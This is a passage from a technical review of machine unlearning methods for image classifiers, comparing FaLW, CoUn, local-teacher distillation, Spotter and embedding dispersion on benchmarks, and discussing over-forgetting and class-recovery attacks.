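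The paper tests a basic version of the attack and a more advanced one on several benchmarks, networks and unlearning methods. It concludes that both could significantly damage a model's accuracy.

The attack depends on how the service handles deletion requests. The unlearning methods in these tests train on the uploaded data and use no retained data to protect the other classes. Retraining would not be vulnerable in the same way, because the operator would use a request only to decide which stored record to leave out. An operator who keeps the original records can also unlearn those instead of the uploaded copy, although this wouldn't stop someone who planted harmful data before training.

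The loss of accuracy shows that a service can't judge the risk of a deletion request only by how few examples it contains. It can't be used to estimate the collateral damage from honest requests, because the malicious user designs the request to cause harm.

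## Experiments with methods that limit the push

If the excess push on deleted examples causes over-forgetting and the accompanying damage, a method that limits the push should produce a model closer to the retrained one. Researchers have tried weakening the push on deleted examples once the model's confidence on them has fallen enough, training only on retained data, replacing wrong labels with estimates of the retrained model's predictions, and holding the model's predictions steady near a forgotten class.

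### Weakening the push on each example

The operator doesn't know the retrained model's prediction for a deleted example, so Yu and colleagues estimate it from images the model never trained on. For example, the model's confidence on unseen trucks is roughly the confidence it should have on deleted trucks after unlearning. Their method, FaLW, uses this estimate to adjust each deleted image's weight in the unlearning loss.

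During unlearning, the method repeatedly runs the current model on a held-out set of images. For each class, it calculates the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of the probabilities that the model gives to the true class. For a deleted image of that class with probability *p*, the weight is

*w* = 1 + sign(*z*) · tanh(|*z*|), where *z* = (*p* − *μ*) / *σ*

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so *w* lies between 0 and 2. The method multiplies the image's unlearning loss by *w*. With a fixed wrong label, the downward push on the true class is then *w* times *p*. For a class with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10:

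| Probability of the true class | *z* | Weight | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 1.995 | 1.80 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | −1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | −3 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The push almost vanishes at 0.30, but its weight is still 1 at the mean, where the push should end. If nothing opposed the push, a deleted image would move past the mean and slow down only one or two standard deviations below it. Even a weight of zero would not pull the image back, so FaLW has to rely on training on retained images to raise the probability again.

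The estimate gives every image in a class the same target. If retraining would produce confidences of 0.93, 0.70 and 0.20 on three deleted truck images, FaLW would steer all three towards the average confidence on unseen trucks. The target is also computed from the model being edited, so it falls if unlearning lowers confidence on unseen trucks.

Yu and colleagues compared FaLW with SalUn on forget sets of different sizes. A larger *γ* means that the deletions are concentrated in fewer classes. The table shows the average gap to retraining in percentage points.

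| Dataset and network | *γ* | Share deleted | SalUn | FaLW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1/4 | 10% | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1/4 | 20% | 2.44 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1/4 | 30% | 1.54 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1/4 | 40% | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1/2 | 40% | 2.14 | 0.40 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-16 | 0 | 50% | 2.85 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-16 | 1 | 10% | 2.45 | 0.35 |

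FaLW was closer to retraining in every row. The large improvement at 20% of CIFAR-100 is probably partly due to a poor SalUn run. SalUn's retain accuracy was 96.92% in that test but at least 99.95% in the other three CIFAR-100 tests, and about half of its average gap came from retain and test accuracy. On the deleted images, accuracy was 59.71% with SalUn, 61.74% with FaLW and 62.09% after retraining.

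Applying the weights to plain random labelling gives a clearer test, because that method over-forgot much more. In the same setting, the weights raised its accuracy on the deleted images from 47.49% to 62.24%, almost exactly the retrained model's figure. Accuracy on the retained images also rose, from 96.99% to 99.97%, although the weights apply only to the deleted images. Weakening the push therefore removed the over-forgetting, as far as accuracy can measure it, along with a general loss of accuracy on the retained images.

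The weights helped gradient ascent much less. It had under-forgotten, leaving accuracy on the deleted images at 95.22%, and FaLW can at most double the push on an image, so a very small push stays small. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points on the deleted images and by 6.0 on the retained ones, so the stronger push did not affect the deleted images more than the rest. The average gap fell only from 19.07 to 16.47.

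### Correcting for rare classes in the forget set

SalUn's over-forgetting was worst in the tail classes, which supply few of the deleted images. Yu and colleagues therefore add a balance factor *B*, which makes the weights respond faster in those classes:

*w* = 1 + sign(*z*) · tanh(|*z*|)<sup>1/*B*</sup>, where *B* = (average number deleted per class / number deleted from this class)<sup>*τ*</sup>

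Here *τ* is a setting that was kept between 0.1 and 0.2. If *τ* is 0.2 and a class loses 15 images when the average class loses 150, *B* is about 1.58. For an image half a standard deviation below the mean, the weight then falls from 0.54 to 0.39, so the push weakens earlier.

The table shows how far accuracy on the deleted images was from retraining, in percentage points, after the deletion of 30% of CIFAR-100.

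| *γ* | Balance factor | Head classes | Middle classes | Tail classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | No | +0.51 | −9.98 | −12.19 |
| 3/2 | Yes | +0.69 | −8.04 | −9.46 |
| 2 | No | +1.22 | −12.56 | −18.76 |
| 2 | Yes | +1.33 | −10.71 | −13.04 |

The balance factor reduced the error in the tail classes by between a fifth and a third, with almost no increase in the head classes. But a tail-class image was still much less likely to get the right label than after retraining. This may be because updates for the many head images also change the predictions for tail images, even when the tail images' own weights are near zero. Hayes and colleagues saw something similar in a language model, where strings they had dropped from unlearning kept losing probability.

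Yu and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot FaLW's embeddings for the six classes in which SalUn had pushed deleted images away. With FaLW, the deleted images stayed close to the retained images of their class, much as they did in the retrained model.

The main limitation that Yu and colleagues acknowledge is that an operator has to keep unseen labelled examples of every class in the forget set, enough to estimate a standard deviation. The bell curve behind *z* is also a rough fit, since probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. A version based on the beta distribution, which stays within those limits, had a larger average gap in both tests (1.06 compared with 0.33 on CIFAR-100, and 0.91 compared with 0.35 on TinyImageNet). Yu and colleagues attribute this to unstable estimates of the distribution's shape.

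### Training only on retained examples

CoUn, a method from Khalil and colleagues, continues to train the original model on the retain set alone, so it never pushes the deleted examples directly. It combines a cross-entropy loss on the true labels with a contrastive loss, which works on embeddings and ignores the labels.

For each retained image in a batch, the method makes two randomly altered versions, for example by cropping or flipping the image. Let *z*<sub>*n*</sub> and *z*′<sub>*n*</sub> be their embeddings, scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss for image *n* is

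*ℓ*<sub>*n*</sub> = −log [ exp(*z*<sub>*n*</sub>·*z*′<sub>*n*</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z*<sub>*n*</sub>·*z*′<sub>*j*</sub>/*T*) ]

The sum covers every image in the batch, and *T* is a constant. CoUn also computes the loss with the two versions swapped, averages over the batch, and adds the result, weighted by *λ*, to the cross-entropy loss.

Reducing this loss pulls the two versions of an image together and pushes the image away from all the others, including those of its own class. Suppose a batch contains two trucks and a frog, and *T* is 0.1. The first truck's embedding has a similarity of 0.9 to its own second version, 0.8 to the other truck and 0.1 to the frog. The other truck's term then makes up 27% of the sum in the denominator, and the frog's about 0.02%. The push away from each image is proportional to its share, so nearly all of the push on the first truck is away from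 the other truck.

The contrastive loss therefore loosens the class clusters, and some images can drift towards similar images from other classes. Cross-entropy holds the retained images in place, but neither loss includes the deleted images. According to Khalil and colleagues, the deleted images move to the retained images they resemble most. For an image of an ordinary truck, these will usually be images of other trucks.

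They support the method with a theorem that limits the error rate on retained images. They argue that because the limit doesn't hold for deleted images, the error rate on those images must be higher. This doesn't follow, because the error rate could still be low without the limit.

Fine-tuning on the retain set is a useful comparison for CoUn because it is essentially the same method without the contrastive loss. The table shows average gaps in percentage points after random forgetting.

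| Dataset and network | 10% deleted: fine-tuning | 10%: SalUn | 10%: CoUn | 50% deleted: fine-tuning | 50%: SalUn | 50%: CoUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 1.66 | 1.47 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 3.36 | 2.95 | 1.39 | 6.89 | 4.91 | 1.30 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 2.76 | 2.55 | 1.95 | 3.62 | 5.17 | 1.59 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 3.56 | 3.13 | 1.31 | 7.80 | 4.24 | 0.85 |
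| CIFAR-100, ViT | 14.78 | 4.03 | 3.80 | 21.05 | 5.84 | 3.91 |

In all ten experiments, CoUn had the smallest gap of the six methods tested, though sometimes only narrowly. With ViT and 10% of the data deleted, NegGrad+ had a gap of 3.98.

CoUn also didn't show SalUn's pattern of correct answers with too little confidence. In all five experiments with 10% deleted, its models made slightly fewer errors on the deleted images than the retrained models did, and the membership attack labelled fewer of those images as non-training data, which both indicate mild under-forgetting. With 50% deleted, the error rate was never more than 0.2 points above the retrained model's, and the attack again labelled fewer deleted images as non-training data in every experiment. CoUn, which doesn't push forgotten examples away directly, showed no sign of over-forgetting across the forget set as a whole.

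But CoUn often lost accuracy on new images. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, its test accuracy was 72.88% after 10% of the training data was deleted, compared with 75.56% for retraining. With 50% deleted, it was 65.60%, compared with 68.41% for retraining. The gap reached 5.4 points with ViT and 10% deleted. Plain fine-tuning had a test accuracy of 76.75% in the ResNet-18 experiment with 10% deleted, so the contrastive loss probably caused the drop.

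Some of CoUn's apparent forgetting is part of this general decline. In that experiment, adding the contrastive loss to fine-tuning raised the error rate on deleted images from 16.39% to 22.01%, close to the retrained model's 24.26%, but it also raised the error rate on test images from 23.25% to 27.12%. These two rates should be nearly equal, and CoUn only narrowed the gap between them from 6.9 points to 5.1. With 50% of the images deleted, it narrowed the gap more, from 8.5 points to 3.0.

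Measurements of embeddings also show a small error. Khalil and colleagues deleted the truck class from CIFAR-10 and measured how far the trucks lay from the centre of the automobile cluster, rescaling the distances to make the models comparable. The distance was 0.93 in the original model, 0.90 in the retrained one, 0.87 with CoUn and 0.86 with fine-tuning. CoUn and fine-tuning therefore moved the trucks slightly closer to the automobiles than retraining did. The differences are tiny and reported without a measure of variation between runs, but they suggest that a deleted class can move too far even when no loss acts on it directly.

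CoUn's advantage over SalUn can't be due only to not pushing the deleted images, because fine-tuning doesn't push them either and usually did worse than both. Adding the contrastive loss also helped NegGrad+, which does push the deleted images. On CIFAR-10, it cut the average gap by 44.8% with 10% of the images deleted and by 50.0% with 50% deleted.

An operator would also have to set the weight *λ* and the constant *T*. Khalil and colleagues found that the average gap depends strongly on *λ*, but computing that gap requires a retrained model. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with 10% of the data deleted, CoUn needed about 35% as much computation as retraining, so it saves less computation than most approximate methods.

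### Soft labels from a local teacher

FaLW estimates one target for a whole class. Dolgova and Stich estimate a separate target for each deleted image, to reduce the target mismatch that they blame for damage to similar examples. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, works as follows when the deleted images come from one class:

1. Average the original model's embeddings of the deleted images, and find the retained images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that average. The CIFAR-100 experiments use 1,000 of them.
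2. Train a small new network, the teacher, on these neighbours with their true labels. The teacher never sees a deleted image during training.
3. Run the deleted images through the teacher. Keep the three highest probabilities for each image and rescale them to sum to 1. These are the image's soft labels.
4. Train the original model on the retain set with true labels and on the deleted images with the soft labels.

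If *ŷ*(*x*) is the teacher's soft label for a deleted image *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the output of the model being edited, the loss is

*L* = Σ<sub>retained</sub> CE(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + *β* Σ<sub>deleted</sub> CE(*ŷ*(*x*), *f*(*x*))

CE is cross-entropy and *β* is a weight, set to 2 for CIFAR-100. Suppose the teacher gives a deleted truck image a 0.70 probability of being a truck. The push on the "truck" logit is then *p* − 0.70. It reverses when *p* falls below 0.70 and can pull an over-forgotten image back.

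Dolgova and Stich tested the method by deleting half the couches in CIFAR-100. Its average gap was 2.4 points, compared with 6.6 for influence unlearning, the next best method. Accuracy on the deleted couches was 53.4%, compared with 47.4% after retraining. Accuracy on the retained couches was 97.4%, a loss of 2.2 points, compared with a loss of 11.4 points for random labelling.

Local Teacher Distillation made the model forget more of the deleted couches than the other methods did, yet it damaged the retained couches least, so this improvement did not come from forgetting less.

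The choice of images for training the teacher made a large difference. The next table gives accuracies in percent. The first column of figures is the teacher's accuracy on the deleted couches, and the other columns give the unlearned model's accuracies. The last teacher was a small network trained on the original model's embeddings of the neighbours instead of the images.

| Teacher's training data | Teacher, deleted couches | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Test couches |
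|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most distant retained images | 0.0 | 15.9 | 96.2 | 37.8 |
| Random retained images | 0.3 | 20.0 | 97.6 | 37.6 |
| Nearest retained images | 47.9 | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |
| Original embeddings of the nearest | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 65.2 |
| Retraining, for comparison | – | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 |

A random sample of 1,000 retained images would contain only about five couches, so a teacher trained on it can hardly recognise one. That teacher's soft labels made the unlearned model over-forget the deleted couches by 27 points. Soft labels from the teacher trained on the original embeddings made the model under-forget them.

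This is unusually direct evidence that the targets determine how far a method goes. The unlearning procedure was the same, and accuracy on the deleted couches followed the teacher's. Accuracy on test couches moved in the same direction, as the linear theory predicts. With only 100 test couches, though, the difference of about five points between the nearest and random neighbours is uncertain.

For the retained couches, by contrast, the quality of the targets made almost no difference. They lost 2.1 points with poor targets from random neighbours and 2.2 points with good ones. Accurate soft labels therefore can't explain why Local Teacher Distillation did so much less damage to retained couches than random labelling did. The method also uses a different optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates), but Dolgova and Stich tried that optimiser with random labelling and SalUn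 and found no improvement. The explanation may be the learning rate, or that soft labels are less extreme than a single wrong class.

This result is consistent with the theory, which predicts that when random labelling is combined with training on the whole retain set, the remaining error appears only on new images.

Dolgova and Stich also tested whether the teacher was necessary by building soft labels directly from the labels of nearby retained images. With 1,000 neighbours, accuracy on the deleted couches was 67.1%, above retraining, but the membership attack labelled 99.5% of them as non-training data, compared with 71.3% after retraining. The model again classified many of the images correctly but with too little confidence. Using nearby examples is therefore not enough, because the method must also turn them into reasonable predictions for each image.

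### Where the local teacher falls short

Even with the best teacher, accuracy on test images of couches was 6.6 points below retraining. Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with five other classes, and accuracy on test images of the affected class was 4.6 to 12.9 points below retraining in each case. For sharks, accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 43.3% for retraining and 44.6% for plain fine-tuning.

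On the deleted images, the method was between 4.9 and 6.9 points away from retraining in all six classes. It over-forgot oak trees, apples, roads and sharks, and under-forgot couches and hamsters. Its overall average gap was the lowest of any method for every class. When Dolgova and Stich compared only images of the affected class, the method ranked first for four classes and second for apples and roads.

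The method did worse when they deleted 90% of the couches. It classified 75.6% of the remaining 50 couches correctly, 23.2 points below retraining, whereas fine-tuning got 92.0%. It also over-forgot the deleted couches, with an accuracy of 11.4% compared with 17.2% for retraining. The teacher had at most 50 couches to learn from, so its soft labels may have given the couch class too low a probability. The method's average gap was still only 2.7 points.

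All these experiments delete images from a single class, so it is sensible to search for neighbours around one average embedding. For a mixed forget set, Dolgova and Stich suggest searching around each deleted image or each group of similar ones, but they do not test this.

The method has a practical advantage over FaLW and CoUn because Dolgova and Stich chose its settings without using the retrained model. To choose the number of neighbours, they took one step of gradient ascent on a copy of the original model and checked which retained images it then classified less accurately. The whole procedure took about 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

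### Masked targets near a forgotten class

When an operator deletes an entire class, the true class's probability should fall almost to zero, so a method should not limit that fall. It can instead limit how much everything else changes. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* proposes a method for this, called Spotter, that needs no retained data.

Spotter trains the edited model to reproduce the original model's probabilities on the deleted images, with the forgotten class's probability set to zero.

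The method does the same for slightly altered copies of these images near the boundary with another class, like those used to compute OU@ε, the paper's score for drift from the original model. The loss is

*L* = *λ*<sub>1</sub> *L*<sub>u</sub> + (1 − *λ*<sub>1</sub>) *L*<sub>o</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> *L*<sub>sim</sub>

*L*<sub>u</sub> is the loss on the deleted images, and *L*<sub>o</sub> is the loss on the altered copies. *L*<sub>sim</sub> scatters the embeddings of the deleted images to resist attacks that restore the class. In the main experiments, *λ*<sub>1</sub> is 0.7. An operator can replace *L*<sub>u</sub> with the loss of another unlearning method and keep the other two terms.

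*Unlearning's Blind Spots* adds Spotter in this way to three methods: SalUn without retained data; the method of Zhou and colleagues, which already trains on masked targets for the deleted images; and UNSC, which confines its updates to a subspace chosen to protect the retained classes. The table shows OU@ε and accuracy on test images of the retained classes.

| Dataset and method | OU@ε before | OU@ε after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
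|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 0.1664 | 0.0345 | 89.09 | 93.37 |
| CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues | 0.1216 | 0.0232 | 94.03 | 92.64 |
| CIFAR-10, UNSC | 0.1575 | 0.0089 | 93.92 | 93.43 |
| CIFAR-100, SalUn | 0.4481 | 0.0964 | 17.27 | 48.32 |
| CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues | 0.2405 | 0.0429 | 73.49 | 73.99 |
| CIFAR-100, UNSC | 0.1789 | 0.0418 | 73.89 | 73.00 |

The drop in OU@ε is weak evidence, because Spotter trains the model on almost exactly what the score measures. Accuracy, a more independent test, rose considerably for SalUn and changed by less than 1.5 points for the other two methods. SalUn's gain on CIFAR-100 means less, because its baseline accuracy had collapsed, probably due to poor tuning.

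Another experiment tests the altered copies without the scattering term. Adding the copies to SalUn on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on the retained classes from 89.09% to 93.09%, but adding them to Spotter's own loss on the deleted images only changed accuracy from 94.22% to 94.19%. The copies therefore help when the main loss uses wrong labels, but add little when the deleted images have masked targets. In the SalUn test, setting *λ*<sub>1</sub> to 0.7 also reduced the weight on SalUn's own loss by 30%, so some of the benefit may come from a weaker push.

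Among the 2% of retained test images closest to the forgotten class, Spotter classified 77.22% correctly, compared with 81.11% for the retrained model, 74.44% for the method of Zhou and colleagues and 63.89% for SalUn. Spotter classified only five more images correctly than Zhou and colleagues' method. Both of these methods use masked targets, which could account for most of Spotter's improvement over SalUn.

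Spotter's lead was larger when *Unlearning's Blind Spots* removed 500 people from a face recognition model. Accuracy on the training images of the other people was 98.89% with Spotter, 86.83% with the method of Zhou and colleagues and 98.93% after retraining. This test included the scattering term, so it doesn't show which part of Spotter produced the larger lead.

Masked targets still differ from the retrained model's predictions because they keep the original model's relative scores for the remaining classes, which were learned partly from the deleted images. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* tests only the deletion of whole classes, so its results can't show whether the method would leave a deleted truck image in the truck cluster when other truck images remain in the training data.

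### Which results bear on the cause

The average gaps in these papers aren't comparable enough to rank the methods. After the deletion of about 10% of CIFAR-100 from ResNet-18, SalUn's gap was 1.20 in Yu and colleagues' experiment and 2.95 in Khalil and colleagues'. It was 10.6 in Dolgova and Stich's couch experiment, which used another network and a very different forget set. FaLW's gap of 0.89 and CoUn's of 1.39 are therefore weak evidence about which method is better. Comparisons within a paper can be unreliable too. Without its other two terms, Spotter trains towards the same masked targets as the method of Zhou and colleagues, but its OU@ε on CIFAR-10 was 0.0115, compared with 0.1216 for their method, so settings or implementation can apparently change the score tenfold.

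Experiments that change only one part of a method avoid much of this problem. Comparing random labelling with and without FaLW's weights supports the claim that an excessive push causes over-forgetting and can lower accuracy on the whole retain set. The comparison doesn't test whether the damage concentrates on examples similar to the deleted images, because Yu and colleagues did not measure accuracy on those examples separately.

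The experiment with different teachers supports a more specific explanation, based on the training targets. The same training procedure over-forgot or under-forgot the couches depending on the targets it received, and new couches were affected in the same direction. The size of the push alone does not explain this, because the best teacher produced more forgetting than random labelling but less damage to retained couches. However, retained couches fared about as well with useless targets as with good ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that mismatched targets caused most of the damage to retained couches under random labelling.

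CoUn shows that removing the direct push is not enough to match retraining. Its models did not over-forget on average, but they lost accuracy on new images because of a loss function that used no deleted examples.

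## Experiments that scatter a forgotten class on purpose

Someone who asks a face recognition company to delete every photograph of them may also want the system to stop recognising them. If their embeddings still form a tight cluster, anyone with a few of their photographs can teach the system to recognise them again. Unlearning that leaves the cluster intact therefore fails for this purpose, and scattering the embeddings is a remedy.

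Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *ESC* for this stricter aim, which they call knowledge deletion, from the user's point of view. They write that users can't fully trust the removal if a model can still use the information they asked to remove, even if that ability comes only from the remaining data.

### Why retraining does not remove a class

A model trained without trucks can still group them together using features learned from other vehicles. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without certain classes, then trained a linear probe on its embeddings. The probe correctly classified 75.50% of the test images from the missing classes, compared with 4.61% for a probe on a network with random weights. The grouping therefore comes from training on the other classes, not from the network's architecture.

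Across 36 settings, the probe tended to recognise more of the missing classes when the original model was more accurate. Easier datasets alone could produce that pattern, but recovery also rose with accuracy during retraining. It may therefore be harder to stop better image models from distinguishing a class, even one they were never trained on.

### Recovering a class from five images

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* uses this leftover structure in an attack that needs access to the model's weights but no further training:

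1. Run five images of the forgotten class through the unlearned backbone and average their embeddings. Call the average *p*.
2. Scale *p* to length 1 and use it as the head's new weight vector for the class.
3. Blend the new vector with the old one, *w*, to get *α* *p*/‖*p*‖ + (1 − *α*)*w*. Choose *α* so that accuracy on the retained images falls by no more than one percentage point, which makes the change hard to notice.

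The table shows accuracy (%) on training images after the attack on models that had forgotten one CIFAR-10 class. Before the attack, every model except the original classified fewer than 1% of the forgotten images correctly.

| Model | Forgotten class | Retained classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Retrained | 58.70 | 99.86 |
| SalUn | 95.34 | 97.19 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 83.84 | 99.07 |
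| Random labelling | 64.08 | 99.54 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.54 | 87.77 |

Given five images, the retrained model recognised 58.70% of a class it had never seen. If the standard is retraining, only SalUn's excess of about 37 points over that figure counts as leftover memory. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) follows this logic and treats a class as more clearly remembered if it is easier to recover than it would be from a model that never saw it. Under a knowledge-deletion standard, the retrained model's result is also a failure.

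Results on faces strengthen the objection. After *Unlearning's Blind Spots* retrained a face classifier without 500 people, the attack recovered 78.90% accuracy on them. Recovery was much lower, at 14.00% and 27.12%, for two small vision transformers retrained without one CIFAR-10 class. Those models were only about 75% accurate on the retained classes, which fits the pattern Cai and colleagues found.

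The attack is an imperfect measure of clustering. The new weight vector always has length 1, regardless of the lengths of the head's other weight vectors, so the attack's result depends on the scale of the head as well as on the embeddings.

### Spotter's dispersion term

Spotter combines masked targets with a term that scatters the forgotten class. If *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*n*</sub> are the embeddings of the class's deleted images, scaled to length 1, the term is their average cosine similarity:

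*L*<sub>sim</sub> = (1 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub>·*u*<sub>*j*</sub>

When several classes are forgotten, Spotter averages the term over them. The reason it defeats the attack becomes clearer with *m*, the mean of the scaled embeddings:

*L*<sub>sim</sub> = (*n*‖*m*‖² − 1) / (*n* − 1)

For a large class, the average similarity is almost exactly ‖*m*‖², the squared length of the mean. Reducing it from 0.81 to 0.01 shrinks the mean's length from 0.9 to 0.1, which leaves little common direction for an attacker to estimate from five images. But a low average doesn't rule out smaller clusters. If the deleted trucks formed ten equal, tight groups at right angles to one another, their average similarity would be about 0.1.

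The next table shows how the dispersion weight *λ*<sub>2</sub> affects Spotter on CIFAR-10. The loss includes the protective term on altered copies of the deleted images at *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 0.7 but not at *λ*<sub>1</sub> = 1. A higher OU@ε means more drift from the original model.

| *λ*<sub>1</sub> | *λ*<sub>2</sub> | Recovery by the attack (%) | Test accuracy on retained classes (%) | OU@ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
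| 0.7 | 0 | 99.70 | 94.19 | 0.0094 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.26 | 93.91 | 0.0298 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.18 | 93.36 | 0.0433 |
| 1 | 0 | 99.92 | 94.22 | 0.0115 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 93.71 | 0.0485 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.26 | 91.93 | 0.1466 |

With the protective term, raising the dispersion weight from 0 to 1 almost eliminated recovery and lowered accuracy by 0.28 points, about 25 of the 9,000 retained test images. Without the term, accuracy fell by 0.51 points. That difference is too small to mean much, but at a dispersion weight of 2, accuracy fell by 0.83 points with the term and 2.29 without it. Scattering the forgotten class therefore affects the other classes, and the protective term limits the damage but doesn't prevent all of it, since OU@ε still tripled at a weight of 1.

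SalUn lost more accuracy from scattering. Without the protective term, its accuracy on the retained classes fell from 89.09% to 86.18% at a dispersion weight of 1 and to 83.08% at 2.

Spotter leaves the forgotten class much easier to recover than retraining does when it uses no dispersion, and much harder to recover when the dispersion weight is 1. A weight of 0.1 gave a recovery figure of 62.12% on CIFAR-10, close to the retrained model's 58.70%. After the removal of ten CIFAR-100 classes, the same weight gave 88.32%, compared with 44.58% for retraining, so an operator who wants to match retraining cannot rely on one setting.

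A UMAP plot of SalUn combined with Spotter still showed a small cluster of forgotten images. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* therefore repeated the attack 500 times at each of several sample sizes, up to 100 images, and the highest recovery was 2.26%. This suggests that the combination resists this attack, but the attack relies on an average embedding, which the dispersion term suppresses. A probe trained on many labelled images would be a more independent test.

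### Scattering faces in a retrieval system

A face retrieval system ranks the photographs in a gallery by how similar their embeddings are to that of a query photograph. It has no fixed list of classes, so disabling a class output can't stop it from finding someone. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (Zakharov, 2025) therefore relies entirely on dispersing the embeddings of the person to be forgotten.

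For each pair of photographs of the same forgotten person, the loss is max(0, 0.2 + cos *θ*), where *θ* is the angle between their embeddings. It pushes the pair apart until their cosine reaches −0.2. A "hard" version penalises only each photograph's closest match. The −0.2 limit is meant to prevent excessive dispersion, but at most six embeddings can all have cosines of −0.2 or lower with one another, so if a person has 15 photographs, the loss will always keep pushing some pairs apart.

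Zakharov made a model forget ten people from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, then searched for them in a gallery that included 75,000 photographs of other people. The table gives averages over three choices of the ten people. Compactness is the average cosine similarity among a person's photographs. Mean average precision (mAP) is high when all of a person's photographs rank near the top, and "first match" is the share of searches whose top result shows the right person. The last two columns come from a separate benchmark of people who were not forgotten. All columns except compactness are percentages.

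| Method | Compactness, forgotten | mAP, forgotten | First match, forgotten | mAP, others | First match, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.615 | 88.40 | 98.17 | 70.10 | 74.10 |
| Random labelling | 0.615 | 85.87 | 98.17 | 68.27 | 73.70 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.605 | 84.27 | 97.90 | 67.27 | 73.53 |
| Dispersion | 0.089 | 13.03 | 57.37 | 67.03 | 73.47 |
| Hard dispersion | 0.086 | 11.53 | 56.33 | 67.03 | 73.43 |

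Random labelling and gradient ascent reduced classification accuracy on the forgotten people to below 1% but left their clusters almost intact. A longer run of random labelling on one forget set tightened the clusters, raising compactness from 0.634 to 0.839. This is probably because random labels pull all of a person's photographs towards the same uninformative prediction, so nothing in training pushes them apart.

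Dispersion broke up the clusters and hid most of a forgotten person's photographs from searches, but it lowered mAP for other people by about three points. In more than half of the searches, the top result was still a photograph of the forgotten person. Zakharov suggests this is partly because the data contains near-duplicates.

The mAP for retained people fell further on VGGFace2, which had about 145 training photographs per forgotten person instead of 15. Hard dispersion reduced mAP for forgotten people to 1.53%, but it also reduced mAP for retained people from 70.10% to 57.30%. With the ordinary version, mAP for retained people was 63.23%. Zakharov attributes the larger drop to the method having no loss that protects retained people and not being tuned for the larger number of photographs.

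### Removing features or imitating another class

A class can also be made harder to recover without scattering it. ESC, a method by Lee, Park and colleagues, finds the main directions along which the deleted images' embeddings lie and removes those directions from every embedding. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe then recognised 8.53% of the deleted images, compared with 41.28% after retraining and 86.83% after SalUn. In later tests by Cai and colleagues, a small neural network recovered more from ESC's embeddings than a linear probe did, so some of the information remained in a form that was harder to extract.

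Gao and colleagues instead tie each class's head weights to its average embedding, so the model can't forget a class just by reversing those weights. The results depended heavily on the unlearning method. One method trains the model on noise that raises its error and then repairs it. With that method, probe accuracy on a deleted CIFAR-10 class was 31.16%, far below the retrained model's 77.35%. With random labelling and SalUn, probe accuracy stayed near 85% and the models themselves still classified about 80% of the class correctly, so tying the weights mostly stopped these two methods from forgetting.

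Cai and colleagues argue that moved embeddings remain detectable unless they match those of a remaining class. Suppose a method sends a share *π* of the deleted trucks to the frog class. Let *Q* be the distribution of their new embeddings and *P* the distribution for real frogs. If all classes are equally common and the head labels the moved trucks as frogs, the best possible classifier recognises them as trucks with probability at most

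KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) / (*π* − 1 − ln *π*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. When the trucks are spread equally over nine classes, the denominator is about 1.31, so a divergence of 0.05 limits recognition to about 4%. A scattered class resembles no real class, so this bound gives it little protection.

Cai and colleagues' method, ERASE-M, therefore moves each forgotten image to a randomly chosen remaining class and matches both the centre and the spread of that class. Across 21 settings, a small neural network recovered 0.09% of the forgotten classes, compared with 80.94% after retraining. A detector trained to spot forgotten images had an AUC of 54%, close to guessing. Matching only the centres raised the AUC to about 74%. They did not test Spotter, so the comparison with deliberate scattering remains theoretical.

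ERASE-M can stop customers from recognising a person by changing the embeddings a service releases. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model keeps everything it learned from that person's photographs.

### Which aim makes which outcome correct

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that papers often combine. Let *D* be the training data, *S* the forget set, and *S*<sub>full</sub> every training example of the concept that *S* represents. "Untraining" should produce a model like one trained on *D* without *S*, while "unlearning", in the paper's narrower sense, should produce a model like one trained on *D* without *S*<sub>full</sub>, even if the operator supplies only some of those examples.

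Scattering is harder to justify in random forgetting, where a person asks for one truck photograph to be deleted, not for the model to forget trucks. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained with an example classifies it correctly, minus the probability for a model trained without it. For an ordinary truck the score is close to zero, so forgetting the photograph should barely change how the model classifies it. Scattering such photographs would create errors that retraining wouldn't, and could reveal which photographs someone had deleted. In this setting, Lee, Park and colleagues accept the usual standard and judge their own results by the average gap from a retrained model.

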